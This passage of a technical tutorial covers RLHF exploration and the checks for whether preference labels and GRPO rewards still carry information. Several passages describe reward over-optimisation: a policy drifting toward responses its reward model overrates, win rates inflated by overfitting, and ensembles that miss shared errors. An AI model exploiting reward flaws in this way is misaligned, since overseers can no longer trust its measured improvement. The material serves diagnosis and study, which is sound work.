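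A loop that keeps narrowing its policy is closer to the economic model. In the original three-response example with β = 1, if the rewards stay fixed and each round's penalty is measured from the latest policy, C's probability is 0.1 in the first round, then 0.045, 0.019, 0.007 and so on. Over unlimited rounds, these probabilities add up to only 0.176, so with 100 pairs per round the operator should expect to see C about 35 times in total. On average, 20 of those appearances come in the first round and fewer than one comes after the fifth.

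The advertiser's errors in the intercept and the slope can offset each other because each sales figure depends on both. With paired feedback, the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, which removes the intercept. Two different responses therefore provide information about the weights even if the policy's average never moves. But a pair of identical responses provides no information, while a repeated budget still provides some about sales. The closest equivalent to the advertiser's mistake is confusing length with detail when the two always change together.

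Kaji and colleagues exclude outside data from their model and say that including it could change their conclusion. Someone training a language model can usually get responses from other sources.

### How long passive exploration can take

*Passive exploration* means relying only on the policy's own randomness to produce new responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that passive exploration can be exponentially slow in *online DPO*, the basic training loop with DPO as the update and one new comparison per round. The paper uses this result to motivate a method that rewards exploration directly.

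Their Proposition 2.1 covers any β below about 0.087. For each such β, they construct a problem with two possible responses. With at least a constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first

½ × exp(1/(8β))

rounds falls short of the best policy by at least 1/8, measured by average reward minus the KL penalty.

The responses have rewards of 1 and ½, and the reference policy gives the better one with probability exp(−1/(8β)). At β = 0.02, this is 1 in 518. The argument then runs as follows:

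1. Training starts at the reference policy, so both samples are the worse response with probability (517/518)², or 99.6%.
2. The DPO loss on two identical responses is log 2 for every policy. The label therefore favours no policy over any other, and training can leave the policy where it is.
3. The next round starts from the same policy. The chance that all of the first 259 rounds compare the worse response with itself is about 37%.

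Throughout this time, the policy's average reward is about 0.50. Moving all the probability to the better response would raise the reward to 1 and add a penalty of 0.02 × log 518 = 0.125, for a net value of 0.875. The shortfall is therefore about 0.37, three times what the proposition guarantees.

The waiting time rises steeply as β falls. The formula gives 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 259 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Each round uses one comparison on the same prompt, and many operators would consider 259 comparisons a small number, but not 134,000. Xie and colleagues note that the same holds for DPO on a fixed dataset from the reference policy, and for versions that collect labels in large batches.

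A small β makes rarer responses worth adopting. Moving all the probability to a response with reference probability q incurs a penalty of β × log(1/q), so at β = 0.02 a reward advantage of 0.5 outweighs the penalty for any response more common than about 1 in 72 billion. Sampling would almost never find most of these. A small β does not itself make the better response rarer in this example, because Xie and colleagues choose a different reference policy for each β. If the better response's probability were held at 1 in 518, it would take about 259 rounds to appear at any β.

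While the policy is stuck, it stays at the reference policy and does not narrow. The failure comes entirely from poor coverage at the start, and later narrowing could only lengthen the wait.

### Guarantees for greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. *Greedy sampling* means fitting the reward to the labels collected so far and moving to the best policy for that estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty. The KL penalty keeps this policy stochastic. Their algorithm draws one response in each pair from this policy and the other from the reference policy.

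They measure performance by *regret*, the shortfall from the best policy added up over all rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with high probability the regret after T rounds is at most a constant times

e^(1/β) × D × log(N T/δ)

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. D, the Eluder dimension, measures how long new comparisons can stay hard to predict from earlier ones. Because the dependence on T is only logarithmic, the average shortfall per round falls almost as fast as 1/T.

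The proof uses the KL penalty as a source of exploration. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward estimate, however wrong, gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times its reference probability. But a response at that minimum is e^(1/β) times less likely than under the reference policy, so it can take e^(1/β) times longer to appear.

| β | Rounds that online DPO can stay stuck | e^(1/β), for greedy sampling | 1/β, with an exploration bonus |
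|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proposition does not apply | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | proposition does not apply | 22,000 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 485 million | 20 |
| 0.02 | 259 | 5 × 10²¹ | 50 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 100 |

The results do not conflict. At β = 0.02, a shortfall of 0.37 per round over 259 rounds gives a regret of about 97, far below what the greedy bound allows. The shortfall in a single round is never more than 2 in this setting, so the bound is not useful in practice until T reaches about 10²¹. At β = 1, the factor in the bound is only 2.7, and the guarantee is useful.

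Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor e^(1/β) is necessary, but the example from Xie and colleagues seems to partly answer that question. While the policy equals the reference policy, either can supply the second response with the same effect, so greedy sampling can get stuck in the same way. Its regret can therefore reach about exp(1/(8β))/16. A sharper proof might reduce the exponent, but replacing the exponential with a power of 1/β would require further assumptions.

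Two other results show what would remove it. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for uncertain responses and obtains a bound proportional to 1/β, as the last column shows. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same dependence on β for greedy sampling without a bonus, with regret that grows with the square of log T. However, it assumes feature coverage, and its bound is inversely proportional to a measure of how good that coverage is. Poor coverage is the whole difficulty in the two-response example, so much of the improvement comes from this assumption.

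Kang gives a stronger guarantee for an easier task. Kang considers only whether the response with the highest fitted reward is truly the best, ignoring the policy's probabilities. Under greedy sampling, where both responses come from the current policy, total regret on this measure stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. The reward model can finish learning which response to choose while the policy's probabilities for the others are still changing.

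The limit is again exponential in 1/β. For pairs, it contains a factor of e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after shifting the rewards to average zero under the reference policy. In the two-response example, B is about ½, which gives e^200 at β = 0.02. Kang also assumes that every candidate reward has a clear best response. This excludes the flat reward that keeps online DPO at the reference policy, but still allows a candidate that ranks the worse response first. If training picked that candidate, the policy would give the better response even less often than before.

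Simulations support both guarantees under easy conditions. Wu and colleagues used six responses and β = 1, and found that greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than methods with an exploration bonus. Kang used β = 1, ½ and ⅓ with six responses that were equally likely under the reference policy. In nearly all contexts, the right response had the highest fitted reward well before round 100. Neither set of simulations tested a small β, and Kang's did not test whether the method finds rare responses.

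### Performing well without knowing the alternatives

Regret can be low even when the reward model is inaccurate for some responses. Wu and colleagues bound the shortfall by 1/β times the average squared error in the reward, averaged over the responses of a policy whose reward lies between the estimate and the truth. An error on a response that this policy almost never gives therefore adds almost nothing to the bound.

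Response C from the earlier example illustrates this. At β = 0.1, with a learned reward of 0, the policy gives it with a probability of 1 in 133,000. The cost of being wrong about C depends on what evaluators would think of it:

| True reward of C | Error in the learned reward | Shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.000007 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.32 |

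An error of 1 does negligible harm if C is terrible and about 2,000 times as much if C is as good as A. The operator can't tell these cases apart from the policy's output, because C hardly ever appears in it. The operator can't use regret to tell them apart either, because calculating it requires the true reward of C.

How much this matters depends on what the operator wants from the feedback. An operator who only needs good answers can accept the first two rows and loses something substantial only in the last. One who wants to report what evaluators think of C, or to rank another model's answers that resemble C, has the wrong number in all four rows. Correcting that number requires comparisons that include C or something like it, unless C's features lie within the span of the pairs already labelled.

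## Checking whether new preference labels still carry information

Comparisons that include rare responses require extra resources, so an operator first needs to know whether current labels still give the reward model new information. Several checks can help, though a bad result on any of them has more than one possible explanation. The check that requires the fewest resources uses ratings that evaluators may already be giving.

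### The share of near-ties

An evaluator who only picks a winner leaves no record of how close the choice was. If evaluators also rate the strength of their preference, the operator can track the share of near-ties in every batch. (With automatic rewards, the counterpart is the share of prompts on which every sampled answer scores the same.)

The best-known example of a rising share of near-ties comes from Meta's Llama 2 chat model. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 weekly batches containing 1,418,091 comparisons, from 5,561 in the first batch to 249,356 in the last. Annotators rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Over time, the share rated "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply and the share rated significantly better fell. Touvron and colleagues think this happened because the model improved,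 leaving annotators to choose between two equally good responses.

Two equally good responses can still differ, and a near-tie between contrasting responses can be far more informative than one between near-copies. The ratings don't show which kind of near-tie was becoming more common. The batches also differed in other ways, because Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and it kept adding annotators. Each pair came from two different model variants, sampled at varying temperatures (a setting for how random the output is), so the ratings don't measure how narrow any single policy's outputs had become.

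Telling whether near-ties come from equal quality or from narrowing would require measuring how similar the two responses in each near-tie are. If similarity rises from batch to batch, that would suggest narrowing. Having every version of the model answer the same prompts would remove the effect of harder prompts. An operator starting now could also split the weakest rating into "the responses hardly differ" and "they differ but are equally good".

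A change in the share of near-ties also affects other statistics, such as a reward model's average accuracy. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs in which they rated one response significantly better, 67.5% of those in which they rated it better, 60.9% of those in which they rated it slightly better and 54.7% of the rest. If the four ratings were equally common, its average accuracy would be 66.0%. If their shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in that order, the average would be 61.7%, even though accuracy within each category was the same. Operators should therefore report accuracy separately for each rating.

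For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta discarded pairs that annotators had rated as similar, and trained the reward model and the policy only on pairs where the chosen response was rated better or significantly better. This filtering removes many noisy labels, but it also removes near-ties between contrasting responses, which show how evaluators weigh one quality against another. It also hides the rise in near-ties as outputs converge, so the operator should count them before filtering.

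The size of the score gap may matter less than this filter suggests. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares ways of selecting training pairs for a model that handles both images and text. Training on the pairs with the largest gaps gave an overall score of 61.01, compared with 60.76 for random pairs and 59.96 for the pairs with the smallest gaps. But all the pairs had to exceed a minimum gap, so the comparison provides little evidence about true near-ties.

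### Agreement between evaluators

Sending some pairs to two or more evaluators shows how reproducible the labels are. If each evaluator independently picks the better response with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreement rate is 50% at a reward gap of 0, 61% at a gap of 1 and 85% at a gap of 2.4, which was the most informative gap in the earlier one-feature example. Labels can therefore be useful even when evaluators often disagree, and near-perfect agreement may only mean that the better response in each pair is obvious.

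Annotators agree less when the compared responses are close in quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators agreed substantially more on three clearly different systems than on the full set of six, which included several of similar quality. In Touvron and colleagues' final evaluations, reliability ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was also lower for closely matched models. Agreement moves towards chance both when two responses are nearly identical and when they differ but are about equally good, so low agreement cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

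People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They picked the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first rated it "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had rated it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

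Agreement figures also depend on how the operator treats ties. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators judged 120 pairs and could call a tie. In 63% of the disagreements among five of them, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a side. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well. Adding or removing a tie option can therefore change measured agreement even when the responses stay the same.

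Unclear instructions are another possible cause. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) revised its instructions after several pilot rounds, and the rate at which annotators did not contradict one another on comparisons rose from 0.63 to 0.75. A change of evaluators can also matter. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on the same pairs and finds large disagreement between the two groups on individual items.

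The operator can test for these causes by mixing some old pairs into each new batch without telling the evaluators. If agreement holds steady on the old pairs but falls on the new ones, the responses have probably changed, rather than the evaluators or their instructions. This test requires keeping each evaluator's labels separate. Some public datasets can't support it, including HelpSteer2, which contains only aggregated scores, and PRISM, which has only one participant per conversation.

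When the evaluator is itself a model, an operator should check its agreement with people specifically on near-ties. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that the ratings of reward models and model judges correlated significantly less with human ratings when the responses were of similar quality. It suggests this is because these models mostly learn from clearly different responses. If so, a model evaluator becomes less reliable as the loop produces more near-ties.

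### Similarity of the paired responses

The operator can most directly separate near-copies from contrasting responses by measuring how similar the two responses in each near-tie are. The measure can be the feature difference d or the cosine similarity of the two representations, with the same prompts and sampling temperature in every round.

Average similarity across all prompts can be misleading because convergence varies with the type of prompt. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which is higher when responses share more of their wording. On factual prompts, later versions of the model gave increasingly similar answers even at high temperatures. On creative prompts, raising the temperature still produced variety, much as it did before reinforcement learning.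 A question about a capital city has one right answer, so convergence on that answer is welcome. The operator should compare similarity with the number of good answers a prompt allows.

Sampling at several temperatures also shows how easily variety can be recovered. If a small increase in temperature restores it, the alternatives are still common enough for sampling to find. If it doesn't, more labels on the policy's own responses will probably add little information. Even when the sampled pairs are dissimilar, they may still cover the possible responses poorly.

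### Disagreement within a reward-model ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models that differ only in the randomness of their training. Where the labels don't determine a reward gap, the models may estimate it differently.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions. The median variance of their scores for the preferred response ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts. Only the gap between two responses' rewards affects predictions, so the operator should measure disagreement about that gap rather than about individual scores. The models also disagreed about gaps, though much less on reasoning prompts.

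The reward models in an ensemble may disagree little on new pairs because they have learned the preference well, or because the responses are so similar that any reward model would score them alike. The operator can check by running the ensemble on responses from other sources. If the models agree on the policy's own pairs but disagree widely on the other responses, the labels have not determined the preferences among those other responses.

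Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) writes each judge's error as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all judges and uⱼ is specific to judge j. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean, and subtracting the mean removes c. If ten reward models all score response C from the earlier example 1.5 too low, their scores don't disagree. Models that start from the same network and learn from the same labels probably share many errors. Without further assumptions, finding these errors requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

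### Accuracy on a fixed set of outside pairs

A fixed test set can provide evidence of whether new preference labels still carry information. The operator collects responses from other models, earlier versions of the same model and people, has evaluators compare them, and never trains on those comparisons. The operator then tests each new reward model on the same set.

The set has to include responses that the policy didn't generate, because the policy influences its reward model's training data. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show that the gradient for a policy that accounts for this influence contains a term that ordinary training omits. Without that term, the policy can move towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses can reinforce the error.

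New labels usually correct such errors, but a reward model too simple to represent the evaluators' preferences may be unable to lower one response's score without distorting the scores of others. In small neural-network experiments, Gauthier and colleagues found the failure particularly likely when the reward model lacked capacity.

Good accuracy on a fixed set does not guarantee good accuracy on the current policy's responses. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model fitted to earlier responses can remain wrong for later ones even with unlimited data. This happens when no version of the reward model fits human preferences exactly, because the best-fitting version then depends on which responses are in the data. An operator therefore also needs to measure accuracy on the newest batch. *From Approximation to Emergence*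 adds that high overall accuracy can hide systematic failure on some prompts or for a minority of raters, so both accuracy figures are worth breaking down by prompt and rater.

Each pair in the fixed set also needs several labels, because an operator with only single labels might conclude that training achieved nothing when it had helped. In an experiment for *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's account of training conversational characters, three annotators judged every pair, and the researchers trained reward models on different versions of these labels. The models that rate responses separately changed by between −0.1 and +1.2 percentage points when scored against one randomly chosen label per pair. They gained 3.8 to 4.1 points on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

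A second reward model trained on different data is a cheaper outside check. The twelfth version of Meta's character model beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time when scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time when scored by one trained on internal conversations. In a week-long test with real users, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large divergence between the two reward models, as a sign of overfitting. Touvron and colleagues similarly checked Llama 2 with a reward model trained on public datasets and found no divergence.

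### Testing each batch before and after training on it

The most useful check compares the reward model's accuracy on a new batch before and after it trains on that batch. *CharacterFlywheel* reports both figures for two kinds of data. Annotators either judged the final responses in completed conversations or chatted with a character and judged each reply as it came. In the table, "before" is the reward model trained on all earlier batches, and "after" is the one trained on those batches plus the new one.

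| Batch | Completed conversations, before | After | Live chats, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Accuracy before or after training means little on its own. An accuracy of 51% before training could mean that the labels are random or that they follow a pattern the reward model has not learned. An accuracy of 63% after training could come entirely from what the reward model had learned earlier. A rise from 51% to 63% suggests that the new labels contained a consistent pattern that the reward model had not yet learned.

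If the reward model's accuracy stays low after training on the new labels, the labels are probably noise, or the model cannot represent what evaluators are responding to. If accuracy was already high before training, the batch mostly repeats preferences the model has already learned. The operator can use agreement between evaluators to judge what counts as high, since no reward model can reliably predict choices that evaluators make almost at random.

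The test is fair only if the operator keeps the scored pairs out of training, because a large network can memorise random labels. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 pairs from each batch. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, far below the gains of 12 to 17 points in the table. If the model had simply memorised the scored pairs, Meta's "after" figures would probably have been much closer to 100%.

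On the December batch of completed conversations, reward models trained on data up to September, October and November scored 57.5%, 55.5% and 61.9%. Adding the December labels raised accuracy to 74.2%. Having more data of any kind explains little of this gain, since adding both the October and November data raised accuracy by only 4.4 points.

A new pattern in the labels may come from new annotators or changed guidelines rather than a preference worth learning, although Meta deliberately kept its guidelines nearly constant. Later reward models were only slightly more accurate on the September batch than the first model trained on it, so the new labels added little information about earlier preferences.

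Meta's labels therefore remained informative, but its pairs were more varied than two samples from one policy. The team drew alternative responses from a pool of models or had a model rewrite them. It also filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so the reward model would not learn to rely on either.

### A shrinking signal and its repair

The preference signal seems to have weakened in the self-judging loop that *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* describes. Llama 3.1 8B scored its own answers and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen and rejected responses. Over four rounds, the gap between their scores shrank ninefold, while the cosine similarity of their representations rose.

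The DPO gradient for one pair shows why this could matter:

−β × (1 − σ(m)) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Here m is the reward gap that the policy itself implies, and ∇log π(y) is the direction of parameter change that makes response y more likely. The factor 1 − σ(m) always lies between 0 and 1. The paper shows that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations, so the bracket goes to zero as that distance does. The constant is finite because the gradient changes smoothly from one representation to the other.

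*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the exact update for a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. The update points along d and has size proportional to β × σ(−m) × |d|. At the start of training, m is zero, so σ(−m) is ½ for every pair. Making d ten times smaller at that point makes the update ten times smaller and the Fisher information a hundred times smaller.

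The bound does not show that training had stopped. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two representations, so it can rise without the distance going to zero. The model was also still improving. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Preview, was 10.99%, 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69% after successive rounds.

The repair changes where both responses come from:

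1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one. The worst of all 14 becomes the rejected one, so it often comes from the initial model.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary successor, which writes seven more responses. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen response, it replaces it.
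4. The current model trains on the improved pairs, and the next round begins.

Each round of the repair trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four of the original loop. The repaired loop reached a win rate of 29.44%, against 19.69% for the original. Its answers were also longer, and judges tend to favour longer answers. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this, the advantage falls from 9.75 points to 8.02.

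Further experiments tested parts of the repair and replaced the model's own judgments with those of an outside judge, AutoJ-13B. These are the results after the final round:

| Version of the loop | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.69% | 19.92% |
| Rejected responses from the initial model only | 29.06% | 25.73% |
| Full repair | 29.44% | 27.94% |
| Original, outside judge | 28.94% | 19.59% |
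| Full repair, outside judge | 35.40% | 19.87% |

Changing only the rejected responses produced most of the gain. This fits the theory that converging responses had weakened the signal, but doesn't prove it. A response from the initial model differs more from the chosen one, but it is also more clearly worse, so even a poor judge will usually label the pair correctly.

Poor judging is a serious rival explanation. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop on Mistral-7B, another small model, in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They compared the scores the model gave when prompted to act as a judge with the rewards implied by its DPO training. On new pairs, the two disagreed about which response was better 49.5% to 52.5% of the time, about as often as two coin flips would. If the two judges' errors were independent, at least one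 was choosing almost at random. A random judge would also shrink the gap GPT-4o-mini measured, because its "chosen" and "rejected" responses would be equally good on average.

The outside judge raised the original loop's win rate almost as much as the repair did, even though both responses in each pair still came from the current model. That gain disappeared with length control, so the outside judge may mainly have encouraged longer answers. The repair combined with the outside judge reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.61% in the second-to-last round, but its gain disappeared in the final round. When Llama 3.1 70B judged itself, the repair raised its win rate only from 32.91% to 33.66%.

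The repair clearly helped the 8B model, but these results don't show how much of the benefit came from restoring contrast and how much from more accurate labels. As a simple check, an outside judge could pick the best and worst responses from the original loop's samples. If the gap between them recovered, the samples still varied and the model's own judging had failed, whereas if it stayed small, the responses had converged. For a causal test, one could pair each chosen response with two alternatives of equal quality, one similar to it and one different, then train one policy on the similar pairs and another on the different pairs.

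### Symptoms and the checks that separate their causes

| Symptom | Possible explanations | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| More near-ties | Near-copies; equally good but different responses; harder prompts | Similarity within near-ties, on fixed prompts |
| Less agreement between evaluators | Closer responses; new evaluators; unclear instructions | Agreement on old pairs mixed into the new batch |
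| Low accuracy on a new batch | Random labels; preferences not yet learned | Accuracy on held-out pairs before and after training, by strength of preference |
| Little disagreement within the ensemble | Well-learned preferences; near-copies; a shared error | Similarity of the pairs, then accuracy on labelled outside pairs |
| No gain on the fixed set | Nothing new learned about outside responses; noisy test labels | Accuracy on the pairs where several evaluators agree |
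| Rising win rate by the reward model's scores | Real improvement; overfitting to the reward model | A reward model with different training data, or a test with users |
| Smaller score gap between chosen and rejected responses | Converging responses; a judge that picks badly | An outside judge choosing from the same samples |

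## Handling automatic rewards when every sampled answer scores the same

For tasks such as maths and programming, developers can replace human evaluators with an automatic check, which usually scores an answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Near-ties then become exact ties. When every sampled answer to a prompt gets the same score, the scores provide no direction for one of the most widely used training methods for these tasks.

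### How GRPO turns scores into updates

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) compares each answer with the policy's other answers to the same prompt:

1. Sample a group of G answers from the policy and score each one.
2. Subtract the group's mean from each score, then divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
3. Make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

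If 2 of 8 answers pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A set of answers with identical scores is called a *zero-variance group*.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass/fail scores the update for a prompt is exactly

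√(k(G − k))/G × (direction favouring the correct answers − direction favouring the wrong ones)

where k is the number of correct answers. The multiplier is the standard deviation of the scores. With eight answers it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when only one passes and 0 when all agree. A variant named Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation. This squares the multiplier, so zero-variance groups still contribute nothing.

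Groups of answers that all score the same can still change the policy if training includes a KL penalty. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, show that the penalty is the only term left in the update, which therefore pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a small maths model only on 190 problems that it had got right in all 512 attempts or wrong in all 512. The KL penalty dominated the updates, and the model gained no ability.

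### How often it happens

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p and samples its answers independently. All G answers are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so the chance of a zero-variance group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
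| 0.9 or 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using a policy's average success rate can be very misleading. At G = 8, a policy that solves every prompt half the time gets zero variance in 0.8% of its groups. A policy that always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest has the same average, but all its groups have zero variance.

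Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using Llama 3.1 8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. They calculated that 44% of groups would have zero variance at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. They also count 11.2% of the problems as having zero variance at any group size, because the model solved them in all 64 attempts (7.2%) or in none (4.0%). The 4.0% probably includes some problems the model can solve, since a model with a 1% success rate on a problem has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

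*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates in the training logs of a standard GRPO run with G = 8 on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Of the run's 16,882 steps, 58.77% produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. These figures combine all-correct and all-wrong groups, so we can't tell from the rise whether the model was mastering the problems or getting stuck.

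*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of zero-variance groups of 28–45% for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Across 245 runs, the rate early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size. A small model on hard problems would have many zero-variance groups and low final accuracy even if the groups did not cause the low accuracy. The rate is still a useful warning, and it is easy to log because GRPO already computes the standard deviations.

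A higher figure, 85%, is calculated from a pass rate reported in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026). Aphale and Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, to imitate worked solutions for 5.8 passes through the data, then applied GRPO with G = 8. At its worst point, after 200 steps, the model passed only 2.0% of its attempts at 40 test problems. If every attempt had that chance of passing, all eight answers to a problem would fail 85% of the time (0.98^8). The pass rate on the training problems may have been different, because Aphale and Liu had selected those for being neither too easy nor too hard for a related version of the model.

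### Reward variance and the speed of learning

An exact tie is the extreme case of low *reward variance*, a problem that also affects learned reward models. Reward variance is the variance of the scores of the policy's answers to a prompt. For a pass/fail check, it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an answer passes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

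1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts at the start. Making the variance a thousand times smaller therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The gradient shrinks with the variance, and so do the higher derivatives, which stops the gradient from recovering quickly. The bound covers the true reward as well as the learned one.

Accuracy offers no protection. A reward model that gives the policy's three likeliest answers 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 may rank them perfectly but will hardly move the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to achieve a given improvement. A model that gets almost every ranking wrong can be much faster if it gives one good answer a far higher score than the rest. (This proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer.)

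The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and the first reward model scores only the first answer highly while the second scores only the second highly. A policy that sometimes produces the first answer but almost never the second will get varied scores from the first reward model and nearly constant scores from the second. The second reward model works better for a policy that sometimes produces the second answer but almost never the first. A reward model that once separated the policy's answers well may therefore stop doing so as the policy changes during training.

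Razin and colleagues tested these results by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A stronger reward model supplied the "true" reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. A perfectly accurate reward model whose score gaps they had deliberately compressed did worse than less accurate ones. The correlations are based on only a handful of reward models, including the compressed one, which makes accuracy look worse than it otherwise would.

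High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance for every policy was also inaccurate. Training raised that model's scores the most, but the true reward did not rise to match.

GRPO partly avoids the problem of small gaps between scores, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them. This doesn't help when the scores are exactly equal, since there is no gap to enlarge. The division also enlarges gaps that are only noise, and Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) warn in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that it can give too much weight to uninformative groups, especially when scores are continuous.

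### Three causes of equal scores

The policy may have mastered the task, the task may be out of its reach, or its answers may have become so alike that they pass or fail together. Each cause calls for something different:

| Cause | Signs | What can restore a useful signal |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered task | All answers pass, and so do answers to similar new problems | Harder prompts |
| Task out of reach | All answers fail, even in hundreds of attempts and from the starting model | Partial credit or outside solutions |
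| Narrowed answers | Answers are nearly identical, while the starting model gives a mix of passes and fails | More varied sampling or stored answers |

An operator should make sure that the check accepts correct answers before attributing a run of failures to the policy. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to this kind of training, Verma (2026) lists the code that extracts the final answer among the first things to inspect when every reward is zero.

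Eight failures are also weak evidence that a policy cannot solve a task. A policy with a 31% success rate fails eight times in a row about 5% of the time. To be similarly confident that the success rate is below 1%, the operator needs about 300 consecutive failures.

Narrowing is harder to recognise, because the average success rate can stay the same while the rate for each prompt moves towards 0 or 1. Comparing the policy with its starting model helps, because if the starting model sometimes solves a problem that the current policy always fails, training has made correct solutions to that problem rarer. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models with GRPO on primary-school maths problems and tested them on several benchmarks. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the trained model solved fewer problems than its starting model when each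 had 16 attempts, and again when each had 32.

Aphale and Liu's experiment also points to narrowing. They applied GRPO to five versions of the Qwen model, each trained to imitate worked solutions for a different length of time. Longer imitation training raised the success rate before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%, but lowered the best share of problems solved within ten attempts during GRPO from 80.6% to 48.1%. Before GRPO, every version could solve about 90–93% of the problems within 64 attempts, so few problems were beyond their ability. Every version of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which began with success rates of 35–41%, improved under GRPO.

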